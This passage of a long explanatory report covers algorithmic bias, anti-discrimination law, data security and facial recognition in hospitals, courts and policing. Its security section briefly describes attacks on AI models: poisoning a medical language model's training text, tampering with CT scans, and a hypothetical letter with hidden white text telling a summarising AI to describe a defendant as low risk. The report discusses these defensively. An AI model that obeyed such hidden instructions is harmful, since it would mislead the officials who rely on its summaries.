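A more serious problem is that both sides counted arrests, and many offenders are never arrested. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose half the offenders in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one and 60% in the other. The recorded base rates will be 40% and 30%, and an auditor will mistake a difference in policing for a difference in behaviour. None of the three measures can reveal this, because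 error rates and predictive value treat the recorded outcome as the truth, and selection rates ignore outcomes.

### Choosing what to predict

A health-care algorithm shows how much harm can result from predicting the wrong outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial product that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra-care programmes. By industry estimates, such products scored about 200 million people a year. Outside researchers can rarely examine how these products work, but this team had the algorithm's inputs and scores, the outcome it was designed to predict, and the patients' later health records.

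The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling patients with scores above the 55th. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims but not race.

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. These measures are important evidence because a diagnosis count depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, while a blood test measures illness more directly.

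The cause was that the algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost, not how ill the patient would be. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest that poverty, distance, distrust of doctors and discrimination all reduced the care Black patients received. An auditor who checked only whether the predictions were accurate for each group would have approved the product.

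To estimate the size of the problem, the researchers simulated a fair cutoff by replacing the healthiest white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on how ill each patient actually was, information no algorithm has in advance, so the 46.5% figure is not the result of a corrected algorithm, although people often quote it as one.

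A separate experiment gives a better idea of the effect of changing the target. The researchers trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. They again left out race, and they tested the models on patients whose records they had not used in training.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs that the top 3% generated |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
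| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

The third model, which predicted avoidable costs from emergencies and hospital stays, was a compromise between these two. Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the model worse at finding expensive patients. A hospital could therefore defend predicting cost, which was also standard in the industry, if it ran the programme mainly to save money, but not if it said it was helping the sickest patients.

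Human oversight corrected very little of the bias because doctors saw one patient at a time, and the bias was visible only across thousands of patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have produced 26.9%.

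The study covers a single hospital whose patients all had insurance, so the numbers could differ elsewhere. But an auditor may not need such a large dataset to find the same fault. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method, AEquity, which its developers tested on the same choice between costs and illness as the prediction target. With data on 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, AEquity could identify the less biased target.

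Courts must also choose whether a pretrial score predicts any new arrest, an arrest for a violent crime or a missed hearing, and each target will rank defendants differently. If police make far more arrests for drug possession in some neighbourhoods than in others, a score that predicts any arrest will reproduce the difference, even if it has equal predictive value across groups. Predicting only arrests for violent crimes would reduce this problem, although such arrests are rarer and therefore harder to predict.

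### Discrimination in US law

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule causes unjustified harm to a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The care algorithm would be hard to challenge as disparate treatment because it did not use race and nobody appears to have intended harm, but it fits the definition of disparate impact much better.

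*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) sets out the three steps that courts generally follow in employment cases. These steps could apply, for example, to a hospital chain that uses software to screen applicants for nursing jobs.

1. The applicants must show a disparity. If the software advances 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the impact ratio is 0.6.
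2. The chain can respond that the software serves a business need, perhaps by showing that higher scores predict better performance on the ward.
3. The applicants can still win if they prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. This could be another model that predicts performance as well but advances 45% of Black applicants, and that the chain could adopt without undue hardship.

As a first check, regulators have traditionally treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, a standard known as the four-fifths rule. The rule is only a rough guide, and its result can depend on how the auditor describes the outcome. If judges release 99% of white defendants and 97% of Black defendants, the ratio of release rates is 0.98, well above 0.8, even though judges jail Black defendants at three times the rate of white defendants (3% versus 1%).

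Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that fixed ratios also work badly for very small and very large groups. If an employer advances 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio is 0.7, but advancing one more woman would raise it to the 0.8 threshold. If there are 10,000 applicants of each sex and the employer advances 50% of men and 41% of women, the ratio of 0.82 passes, although 900 fewer women advance. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that account for group size.

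Proving that an alternative exists is often the hardest step for claimants. They may need to build a rival model without the employer's data, computers or engineers, and the employer may refuse access by claiming trade secrecy. Cen and colleagues propose a method that needs less data and computing power. The claimant would train as few as seven small models on a sample of the data, measure how accuracy and fairness trade off among them, and extrapolate to a model as large as the employer's. If the employer's model is much less fair than the estimate for equally accurate models, a better one probably exists. So far the researchers have tested this only on artificial data, and they define fairness only as equal selection rates. The employer would also have to hand over a small part of its training data. Requiring employers to search for alternatives themselves, as many lenders already do, would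 be simpler because employers already have the data, computers and engineers.

The law also limits how a designer can fix a disparity. Setting a lower cutoff for one race would bring the error rates closer together, but it could count as disparate treatment because it treats people differently by race. Changing what the model predicts, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the new model applies the same rule to everyone.

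### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against disparate impact and to re-examine cases already under way, according to Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI*. The most important change for hospitals, police and courts concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. For decades, agencies' regulations under Title VI also covered disparate impact.

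The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations on 10 December 2025 without first asking for public comment. Other departments followed in 2026. The Transportation Department announced its change in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department did the same in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Department of Health and Human Services had issued its own final rule by October (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

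Agencies that oversee businesses have also retreated. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Some of the changes face court challenges. A civil rights group is suing to overturn the CFPB's new lending rule, Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports.

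The Justice Department argued that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination and that the old regulations raised constitutional concerns. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the Federal Trade Commission also objected that the doctrine effectively makes companies consider race in their decisions. This can happen when an employer worried about the four-fifths rule quietly adjusts its choices until the ratio reaches 0.8. But the care algorithm is a counterexample, because its designers could have greatly reduced the disparity by predicting illness, without giving the model anyone's race.

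The retreat affects some victims more than others. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so the rejected nurses can still sue whatever the agencies do. Under Title VI, however, only agencies can enforce the disparate-impact regulations, because the US Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue under them. Once the relevant agency repeals its rule, a patient passed over by a cost-based algorithm or a defendant harmed by a biased score has no disparate-impact claim under Title VI. State law may help in some places, and a later administration could restore the regulations. Until then, the federal government lacks one of its main tools against the kind of bias that algorithms are most likely to have.

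### Sensitive data and the EU rule

Comparing error rates between ethnic groups requires knowing or estimating who belongs to which group. European data protection law makes this difficult because it forbids organisations to process "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so a European hospital can check more easily whether its deterioration alert works for women than whether it works for Roma patients.

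The AI Act originally included an exception for testing bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026 the European Union moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The reason was that deployers can cause bias too, and that systems outside the high-risk tier can also discriminate. Anyone who relies on the exception must show that the processing is strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

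- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it;
- no other party receives or sees the data;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
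- its records explain why it needed the data.

The EU's data protection authorities had asked for such limits in January 2026, including a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards, the National Law Review reports. Their caution is reasonable, because a list of patients by ethnicity or religion could do great harm if misused.

The conditions also make testing harder. Suppose the Lisbon hospital suspects that its alert misses deteriorating patients from one ethnic minority. The hospital may now use ethnicity data to find out, but it cannot send the data to the company that built the alert, which probably has better statisticians. If it deletes the data after fixing the problem, it will have to collect them again to check whether the problem has returned. If it never recorded ethnicity, permission to use the data does not help much, because it would have to ask its patients, and some would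 refuse.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also notes that the extended permission does not oblige anyone to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have a separate duty to detect, prevent and correct bias once the high-risk rules apply, but deployers can choose not to use the permission.

### Whether to set a permitted gap

Most frameworks require or encourage testing but set no limit on the gap between groups. The AI Act requires providers to deal with bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination, but gives no numerical limit. NIST's framework leaves the limit to each organisation, and New York City requires employers to publish their impact ratios but sets no minimum ratio.

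There are good reasons for this discretion. A limit has to apply to a particular measure, and Chouldechova's formula rules out meeting strict limits on every measure when base rates differ between groups. The best measure also depends on the use. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* warns that standard fairness measures can have bad consequences in health care if people apply them without considering the patients and the harm each kind of error causes.

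A fixed limit can even make things worse. In the earlier example, the false positive rates were 40% for group A and 17% for group B. If the law allowed a gap of only 5 percentage points, the court could comply by raising group B's rate to 35%. It would wrongly flag 245 people in group B instead of 120, without helping anyone in group A. The legal test for less discriminatory alternatives avoids this result because it depends on whether the organisation could do better at a reasonable cost. For this reason, Cen and colleagues consider the test more flexible than a fixed limit.

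But discretion lets an organisation choose the measure after seeing the results. Broward County could have reported that the predictive value of COMPAS differed by only 4 points between Black and white defendants and left out the 21-point gap in false positive rates. Both figures are accurate, and either would satisfy a framework that only requires "testing for bias". Organisations also cannot rely on standard practice to settle the choice. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that there is no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether health models already in use are biased. Without a limit on the gap, an inspector who finds a large one may struggle to show that it broke any rule, and the people it disadvantages have no standard to cite.

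It would be better to use a numerical threshold to trigger an investigation than to decide whether a system is legal. Before using a score, a court would name the measure that best reflects the harm, which for detention would usually be the false positive rate, and the gap between groups that it considers large enough to investigate. If the actual gap exceeded that level by more than chance could explain, the court would have to look for a less discriminatory alternative and publish its reasons if it kept the original. It should also publish four counts for each group: correct flags, wrong flags, missed cases and people correctly left unflagged. Anyone could then calculate all three measures, as ProPublica's readers could, so the court could not hide a bad result by choosing a flattering measure. The court could still set the trigger too high, so a regulator should be able to reject it before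 the score goes into use.

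## Security of data, models and outputs

A court that tests its risk score for bias needs a file showing each defendant's race, score and later arrests. An intruder can copy the file and expose the defendants' records, or edit it and change the test result. Ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until it pays, can prevent the court from running the test.

Security specialists distinguish failures of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Sealed juvenile records mainly need confidentiality. A deterioration alert depends more on integrity and availability, because a patient is more likely to die from a missed warning than from a leak of her records. Availability also matters in criminal justice, since a judge cannot use a pretrial score that is offline until after the hearing. The FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024) begins from agencies'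 need for "timely and secure access" to data.

### Attacks and ordinary errors

Security concerns attack and misuse, while reliability concerns ordinary errors and drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients, defendants or equipment change. The Lisbon hospital had a reliability failure when its laboratory changed its unit for creatinine and the alert flagged healthy patients. If an intruder had altered the numbers, the nurses would have seen the same false alerts, but the cause would have been a security failure.

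High accuracy in tests on ordinary data does not show that a model is secure. Suppose a model misreads 1 in 1,000 ordinary scans. A hospital that reads 20,000 scans a year can expect about 20 errors, but an attacker who discovers what triggers an error can cause it every time, for any patient they choose.

Frameworks often treat deliberate attacks and accidental faults together because they cause the same harm and many safeguards, such as logs, backups and checks for implausible values, work against both. Staff who see a strange output also cannot tell at first which of the two caused it. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices discusses drift under routine monitoring but also lists it as a cybersecurity risk, because an attacker could make small changes to the input data over time. A hospital that assumed the drift was natural might retrain its model on the attacker's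 data.

### Threats and safeguards

| Threat | Main safeguards | Where the duty comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Data breach | Encryption, limits on access, fast reporting | Data protection law in the EU; medical privacy law and the FBI's policy in the US |
| Corrupted training data | Records of where data came from, control over who can change them | Article 15 of the AI Act; recommended in the FDA's draft |
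| Manipulated inputs | Checks that nobody has altered a file, tests with hostile inputs | Article 15; US device law, in general terms |
| Hidden instructions in documents | Limits on what the model can do, checks against the original document | Article 15, which covers inputs designed to cause mistakes |
| Staff pasting case files into public chatbots | Approved tools, blocked websites, training | The same privacy and security rules as for a breach |

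Breaches can involve the model as well as the records. Someone who sends a model many carefully chosen queries can sometimes infer details of the data that trained it. Deleting a patient's file may therefore not be enough to protect the patient's privacy if a model trained on it is still in use.

Corrupted training data is hard to detect once a model has been trained. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as models trained on clean data on standard medical tests, so a hospital relying on those tests would have missed the problem. Comparing the models' answers with a database of established medical facts caught about 92% of the harmful content. This safeguard depends on having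 such a database, and courts have no equivalent list of correct predictions about defendants.

Manipulated inputs can fool people too. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky and colleagues used AI to add signs of lung cancer to some CT scans and remove them from others. Three radiologists who did not know about the tampering diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with fake tumours and missed the cancer in 94% of the scans with real tumours removed. Human oversight is little help because the reviewer sees the same false image as the model. A digital signature, which shows whether anyone has changed a file since the scanner made it, would be more effective. In criminal justice, someone with access to the court's database could change a defendant's score on a pretrial checklist by deleting the record of a missed hearing.

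Instructions hidden in a document can manipulate a language model because it receives the document and its user's request as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. A defendant could, for example, add white text on a white background to a letter, telling any AI that summarises it to describe him as low risk. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), Clusmann and colleagues hid instructions in medical images and found that these could make all four models they tested produce harmful output. Developers have since trained newer models to resist such attacks, but no known method stops all of them. It is therefore safer to limit the damage an attack can do. A model that summarises letters does not need permission to edit court records, and an official should read the original letter before relying on the summary.

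Staff can cause a breach without any attacker. In 2024 the information commissioner of Victoria, Australia, reported that a child protection worker had entered sensitive details about a family into ChatGPT while drafting a report for a court. The draft also called a doll an age-appropriate toy, although the father had used it for sexual purposes. The commissioner ordered the worker's department to block ChatGPT and similar tools. Blocking works best if staff also get an approved tool, since otherwise some will use the blocked ones on their own phones.

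### Two attacks and their consequences

In June 2024, ransomware disabled the computers of Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for several London hospitals. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. In June 2025 one of them, King's College Hospital, disclosed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors.

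The attack did not involve an AI model, but it shows how one could fail without being tampered with. A deterioration alert that relies on laboratory results would have received none. If it treated missing results as normal, it would have reassured nurses about untested patients. It should instead warn them that its information is incomplete.

One criminal justice example is the data breach at the Legal Aid Agency, which pays for lawyers in England and Wales for people who cannot afford them. In May 2025 the British government announced that attackers had downloaded a large amount of data about applicants, going back to 2010. The data may have included addresses, criminal histories and financial details, which cannot be made secret again once stolen. The agency shut down its online service, and lawyers had to use emergency procedures to apply for funding and get paid during the months before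 it was restored.

Attackers again targeted ordinary databases rather than AI systems. Most evidence of attacks on medical and legal models comes from researchers' experiments, so hospitals and courts with limited money should probably start with passwords, updates and backups. This could change as they let AI systems do more without supervision.

### The EU rule

The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the AI Act's main security rule for high-risk systems. Providers must achieve an "appropriate" level of three qualities and maintain it for as long as the system is in use:

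- **Accuracy.** The instructions must state how accurate the system is and how the provider measured this.
- **Robustness.** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance by having a backup. If it keeps learning after sale, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become the data for later predictions.
- **Cybersecurity.** The system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, it must have protection against corrupted training data, tampered components, deceptive inputs, theft of confidential information and flaws in the model.

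Article 15 of the EU AI Act is unusually specific about the kinds of attack but sets no minimum level of protection. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article. One difficulty is that "unauthorised third parties" may not cover a court clerk who uses a valid password to alter a friend's record. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, which could clarify what level of protection is "appropriate".

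The rule will take effect with the other high-risk duties, but the Lisbon court and hospital already have security duties under data protection law. That law requires them to protect personal data in proportion to the risk and to report most breaches to the authorities within 72 hours.

### The US rules for medical devices

American device makers already have binding duties. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers a device if it contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) interprets this broadly, so that even a USB port counts as an ability to connect. A manufacturer applying to sell such a device must provide:

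- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including how it will disclose them;
- evidence of processes that keep the device secure, with regular updates for known problems and urgent ones for critical flaws;
- a software bill of materials, which lists the components in the device's software.

Most of the FDA's other advice is not binding. The current version of its cybersecurity guidance dates from February 2026. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* that this version replaces references to an older quality regulation. The FDA's separate draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends testing with malformed data and simulated attacks. It was still a draft in October 2026, according to the security company Blue Goat Cyber.

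Draft FDA guidance can still influence what manufacturers do. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a "dramatic increase" in the agency's questions about threats such as corrupted training data. A company seeking approval for its product has good reason to answer them, whether or not the guidance is final.

The FDA also warns that an intruder could use a seemingly low-risk device to reach others on the same network. Sorting systems by the harm each could do alone misses this risk. A connected thermometer could give an intruder access to a surgical robot, even though the thermometer is less dangerous and its maker might reasonably update it less often if that were the only consideration. A hospital should therefore decide how well to protect a device partly by what it connects to, even if the device belongs in the lowest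 risk tier.

### The FBI's policy for criminal records

The FBI's policy protects criminal justice information, such as the criminal histories that police and courts obtain through FBI systems. The current version, 6.1, came out in June 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin* (2026) explains that the policy applies to everyone with access to the information, including private contractors. A company that receives these histories to calculate a county's pretrial scores would therefore have to follow it.

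The policy requires encryption when the information leaves a physically secure location, and training suited to each person's role. Agencies must scan for vulnerabilities at least monthly. The new version also aims to make staff report suspected incidents immediately instead of waiting for confirmation. This is sensible because an intruder can copy a lot of data while an agency investigates.

The California bulletin lists no changes that concern corrupted training data or hidden instructions. An agency could therefore protect its records well and still use a model that someone had tampered with. Enforcement can also lag behind the written policy. The Texas Department of Public Safety's *CJIS Policy & Documents* shows that Texas will audit agencies against version 5.9.5 until the end of March 2027.

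### Contract terms

Contracts can fill some security gaps. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends that agencies keep ownership of their data, set standards for encryption and deletion, and require vendors to report breaches. Vendors should also disclose how they prevent access by foreign governments, and not train models on an agency's data without its explicit written consent.

If the agency allows any sharing, the vendor should anonymise the data by a recognised method such as k-anonymity, which makes each person's identifying details match those of at least k − 1 others. With k = 10, each person in the file would share an age band, sex and district with at least nine others. This offers little protection if everyone in one of these groups has a conviction for the same offence, because anyone who knows that a neighbour in that group is in the file then knows about the conviction.

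The Council on Criminal Justice also advises agencies to reserve the right to refuse updates that change a system's risk. This prevents a vendor from quietly replacing a tested model, but an agency that refuses an update may miss an urgent security fix. The contract should therefore require the vendor to supply security fixes separately from model changes where possible.

### When disclosure helps attackers

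Transparency can make an attack easier. A hospital needs a device's software bill of materials to find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects the device, but an attacker could use the same list to choose a target. The FDA recommends giving the list to users and lets manufacturers share some security information only with users, for example through an online portal.

Cryptographers have long held that a system should remain secure even if an attacker knows everything about its design except the key. This principle applies less well to AI, because someone with a full copy of an image-reading model can test thousands of altered scans in private until one fools it. Keeping the model secret slows this attack but does not prevent it, since an attacker can often learn enough by sending queries or practising on a similar model.

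Whether information should be kept secret depends on what an attacker could do with it. Error rates and bias test results rarely help anyone break into a system, so vendors have little security reason to hide them. Network diagrams and passwords should stay secret. Vulnerabilities need to be secret only temporarily, and many security researchers report them privately so that the manufacturer can release a fix before the public learns the details.

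A vendor may also cite security when its real concern is competition. A court can test the claim by asking the vendor to describe a specific attack that disclosure would make easier. If it cannot, the court should treat the objection as an ordinary trade secret claim.

### Secure access for auditors

Bias testing requires sensitive data, which the organisation must then protect. In the EU, Article 4a of the AI Act prevents even outside experts who could help find bias from accessing this data.

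Auditors can avoid much of this difficulty by running their analysis where the data are already stored, as researchers do with OpenSAFELY, a research platform in England. Researchers write their code using dummy data, and the platform runs it on real patients' records. They receive only tables and charts, after staff have checked that these do not identify anyone. The platform publishes a log of every analysis.

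The company that built the Lisbon hospital's alert could similarly send the hospital a testing program. The hospital would run it and send back the numbers of correct flags, wrong flags, missed cases and correctly unflagged patients in each ethnic group. The company could then calculate the error rates without seeing any patient's ethnicity. This would probably satisfy Article 4a if the counts were anonymous.

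Results for small groups are difficult to publish safely. If only three Roma patients deteriorated in a year and the alert missed all three, neighbours who knew one of them could learn from the published figures that the alert had missed that patient. Three cases are also too few to show that the alert is biased. The hospital could store each year's counts securely and publish the total once it is large enough, but this would delay the discovery of a serious fault.

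The same arrangement can protect a vendor's model. An independent expert could test it on a computer that the court controls, without taking a copy. The New Jersey court similarly let a defendant's experts examine DNA software under a protective order. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends that contracts for substantial-risk systems give independent experts audit rights while protecting intellectual property.

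Secure access alone does not make an audit independent. A hospital that runs the auditor's program could leave out the ward with the worst results, so the auditor needs a way to check that the records are complete. The contract should also let auditors publish the error rates they find, and let the vendor delay publication only of details about security flaws it has not yet fixed.

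## How the rules apply to police, courts and prisons

Police, courts and prisons can search people and lock them up without their agreement, so nobody consents to their algorithms in any useful sense. A suspect who distrusts a police force's software cannot choose another force, the way a bank's customer can move her money. The people harmed by a bad risk score also do not buy the software that produces it, which removes the usual commercial pressure to improve it.

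Constitutional and human rights law limits these agencies even where no statute mentions AI. An American judge can exclude evidence from an unreasonable search, and European judges can rule that surveillance violated someone's right to a private life. Defence lawyers have a professional duty to challenge weak evidence, but they can challenge only what they know about. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so much of the evidence is never tested at trial.

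As the COMPAS data showed, arrest records reflect policing as well as crime, and software trained on them can perpetuate the distortion. If police make twice as many drug arrests in one district only because they patrol it more, the software will rate that district as twice as risky. If they respond with more patrols, they will make more arrests there, and the new data will seem to confirm the prediction. In a 2016 simulation with records from Oakland, California, the researchers Kristian Lum and William Isaac found that such software would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

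### What the AI Act bans, limits and leaves out

The EU's AI Act treats police and courts more strictly than most users of AI, but the strictness varies a lot between uses.

| Use | Status | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime, solely from profiling or personality | Banned | Software may support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
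| Building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV | Banned | None |
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Banned, with exceptions | Three permitted purposes, with approval for each use |
| Searching recorded footage for a suspect's face | High-risk | Approval within 48 hours, except when police are first identifying a suspect |
| Assessing the risk of reoffending or the reliability of evidence; lie detectors | High-risk | None specific to these uses |
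| Helping judges to research facts and law or apply the law to a case | High-risk | Clerical work, such as removing names from judgments, is exempt |
| Anything solely for national security, defence or military purposes | Outside the Act | The Act applies if police later use the system for ordinary law enforcement |

The ban on predicting crime depends heavily on the word "solely". Police may not use software to single out a man as a likely burglar solely because of his age, nationality and address. They may use it to help assess him if they already know that he sold stolen jewellery the day after a burglary. Many scores fall between these cases because an official combines them with her own impression of the person. Those scores are normally high-risk, so whether a system is illegal or merely regulated can depend on how much the official really contributes.

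For live facial recognition, police must satisfy five conditions:

1. Their country has passed a law that permits it. Without one, the ban has no exceptions.
2. They are looking for a missing person or a victim of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or locating a suspect in a listed serious crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years.
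3. They have assessed the effect on fundamental rights and registered the system, although registration can wait in an emergency.
4. A judge or independent authority has approved this particular use. In an emergency police can start first, but they must ask within 24 hours, and must stop and delete everything if the answer is no.
5. They do not take any action with serious legal consequences for a person solely because of a match.

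These conditions limit the reasons police can search, but not how many innocent people they scan. To find one abducted child in a railway station, police have to scan everyone who walks past the cameras. Finding the child may well justify this, but there is a danger that the equipment will stay in place afterwards, and that each later request will seem to cost little because the city has already paid for the cameras.

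The Act treats searches of recorded footage more leniently than live use, though they can reveal just as much about where someone has been. The approval rule for these searches is one of the high-risk duties, so it will not apply before December 2027. The limits on live use have applied since February 2025.

The national security exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on who runs it. The Act does not cover an intelligence service that uses facial recognition only to track foreign spies, but it does cover a police force that uses the same software to look for a burglar. Counter-terrorism can be both policing and national security, so governments have room to choose the label that suits them. Outsiders can rarely check that choice because the relevant facts are usually secret. The European Convention on Human Rights still applies, but people have to discover the surveillance before they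 can challenge it.

### Facial recognition and the *Bridges* judgment

Facial recognition software turns each face into a string of numbers and scores how similar two strings are. If the score passes a threshold, the software reports a possible match. With a higher threshold, the software produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people police want. Live systems compare passers-by with a watchlist. In a retrospective search, an officer uses the software to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with a database, often of mugshots.

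The leading British case began when Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police over its use of live cameras in Cardiff. He had been near them twice, once while Christmas shopping and once at a protest. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three points:

- the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras;
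- the force's data protection assessment was deficient because it had failed to recognise this interference with people's privacy rights;
- the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as British equality law required.

The judges objected that the force did not know whether the software was biased, partly because the manufacturer would not give details of its training data. They did not find that it was biased. An officer checked every match before acting, but the judges did not think this was enough. Such a check may protect a wrongly matched person from arrest, but an officer cannot tell from one case whether the software makes more mistakes with Black faces. Bridges lost on proportionality because the court accepted that the benefits of these two deployments outweighed the small intrusion on him. Police could therefore go on using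 live facial recognition once they had better rules and had tested the software.

### What the British tests found

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's official measurement institute, tested the live facial recognition system used in London and South Wales and published its results in 2023. At the recommended threshold, it found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups. At lower thresholds, the software falsely matched Black people more often than white or Asian people.

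At the recommended threshold, the system recognised 89% of the people on a watchlist and, when the list had 10,000 names, falsely flagged about 1 in 6,000 other people. Suppose 100,000 people pass the cameras, including 20 whom police want. The system will correctly flag about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 17 other people, so only about half of its alerts will be right, even though it wrongly flags very few of the people who pass.

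Facial recognition has produced better results on the street. London's Metropolitan Police reported 10 false alerts from more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025. But 8 of those 10 people were Black. Even if 30% of passers-by had been Black, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided less than once in 600 times. The software may be biased, but a watchlist with many Black faces would also give Black passers-by more chances of a false match. The effect on passers-by is the same either way, and the force should find out which explanation is right.

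Retrospective searches had a much larger problem. In December 2025 the government published the laboratory's tests of the software that police used to search the national database. At one setting, when the person in the picture was not in the database, the software returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

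Police leaders had known about the bias for more than a year. *The Guardian* reported that they raised the threshold to reduce it, then reversed this a month later after forces complained that they were losing investigative leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost matches would have been useful, but many must have been false, and the forces could not reliably tell how many. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant bias in independent tests.

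### New British legislation

Bridges won partly because no clear rules governed the cameras. Five years later, Big Brother Watch still complained in *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that facial recognition had spread among police forces without any specific legislation. The Home Office had opened its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) that December, and it told Parliament that it wanted a framework enabling use "at significantly greater scale".

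The government promised to respond within 12 weeks of the consultation's close but took nearly 38. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog for current and future technologies. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the Police Reform Bill would cover law enforcement and some safeguarding in England and Wales, and businesses would get a separate code.

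Much depends on details that Parliament has yet to settle. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, supports legislation but wants it to define the safeguards. In his earlier *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026), he asked for a "meaningful regulatory regime" that would put principles such as necessity into practice. A watchdog that could only publish criticism would have had little effect on the police forces that wanted their old threshold back. To be effective, a watchdog would need the power to see test results and suspend a system.

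The law could also be too narrow. The legal charity JUSTICE (2026) wants it to regulate what a tool does, such as identifying or profiling people, whatever technology it uses, and to bind every public body that enforces the law, including the tax and benefits authorities. A law that covered only facial recognition would encourage agencies to identify people by their walk or voice instead. A broader law would be harder to write precisely, and vague rules were one of the faults the court found in *Bridges*.

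### Wrongful arrests in the United States

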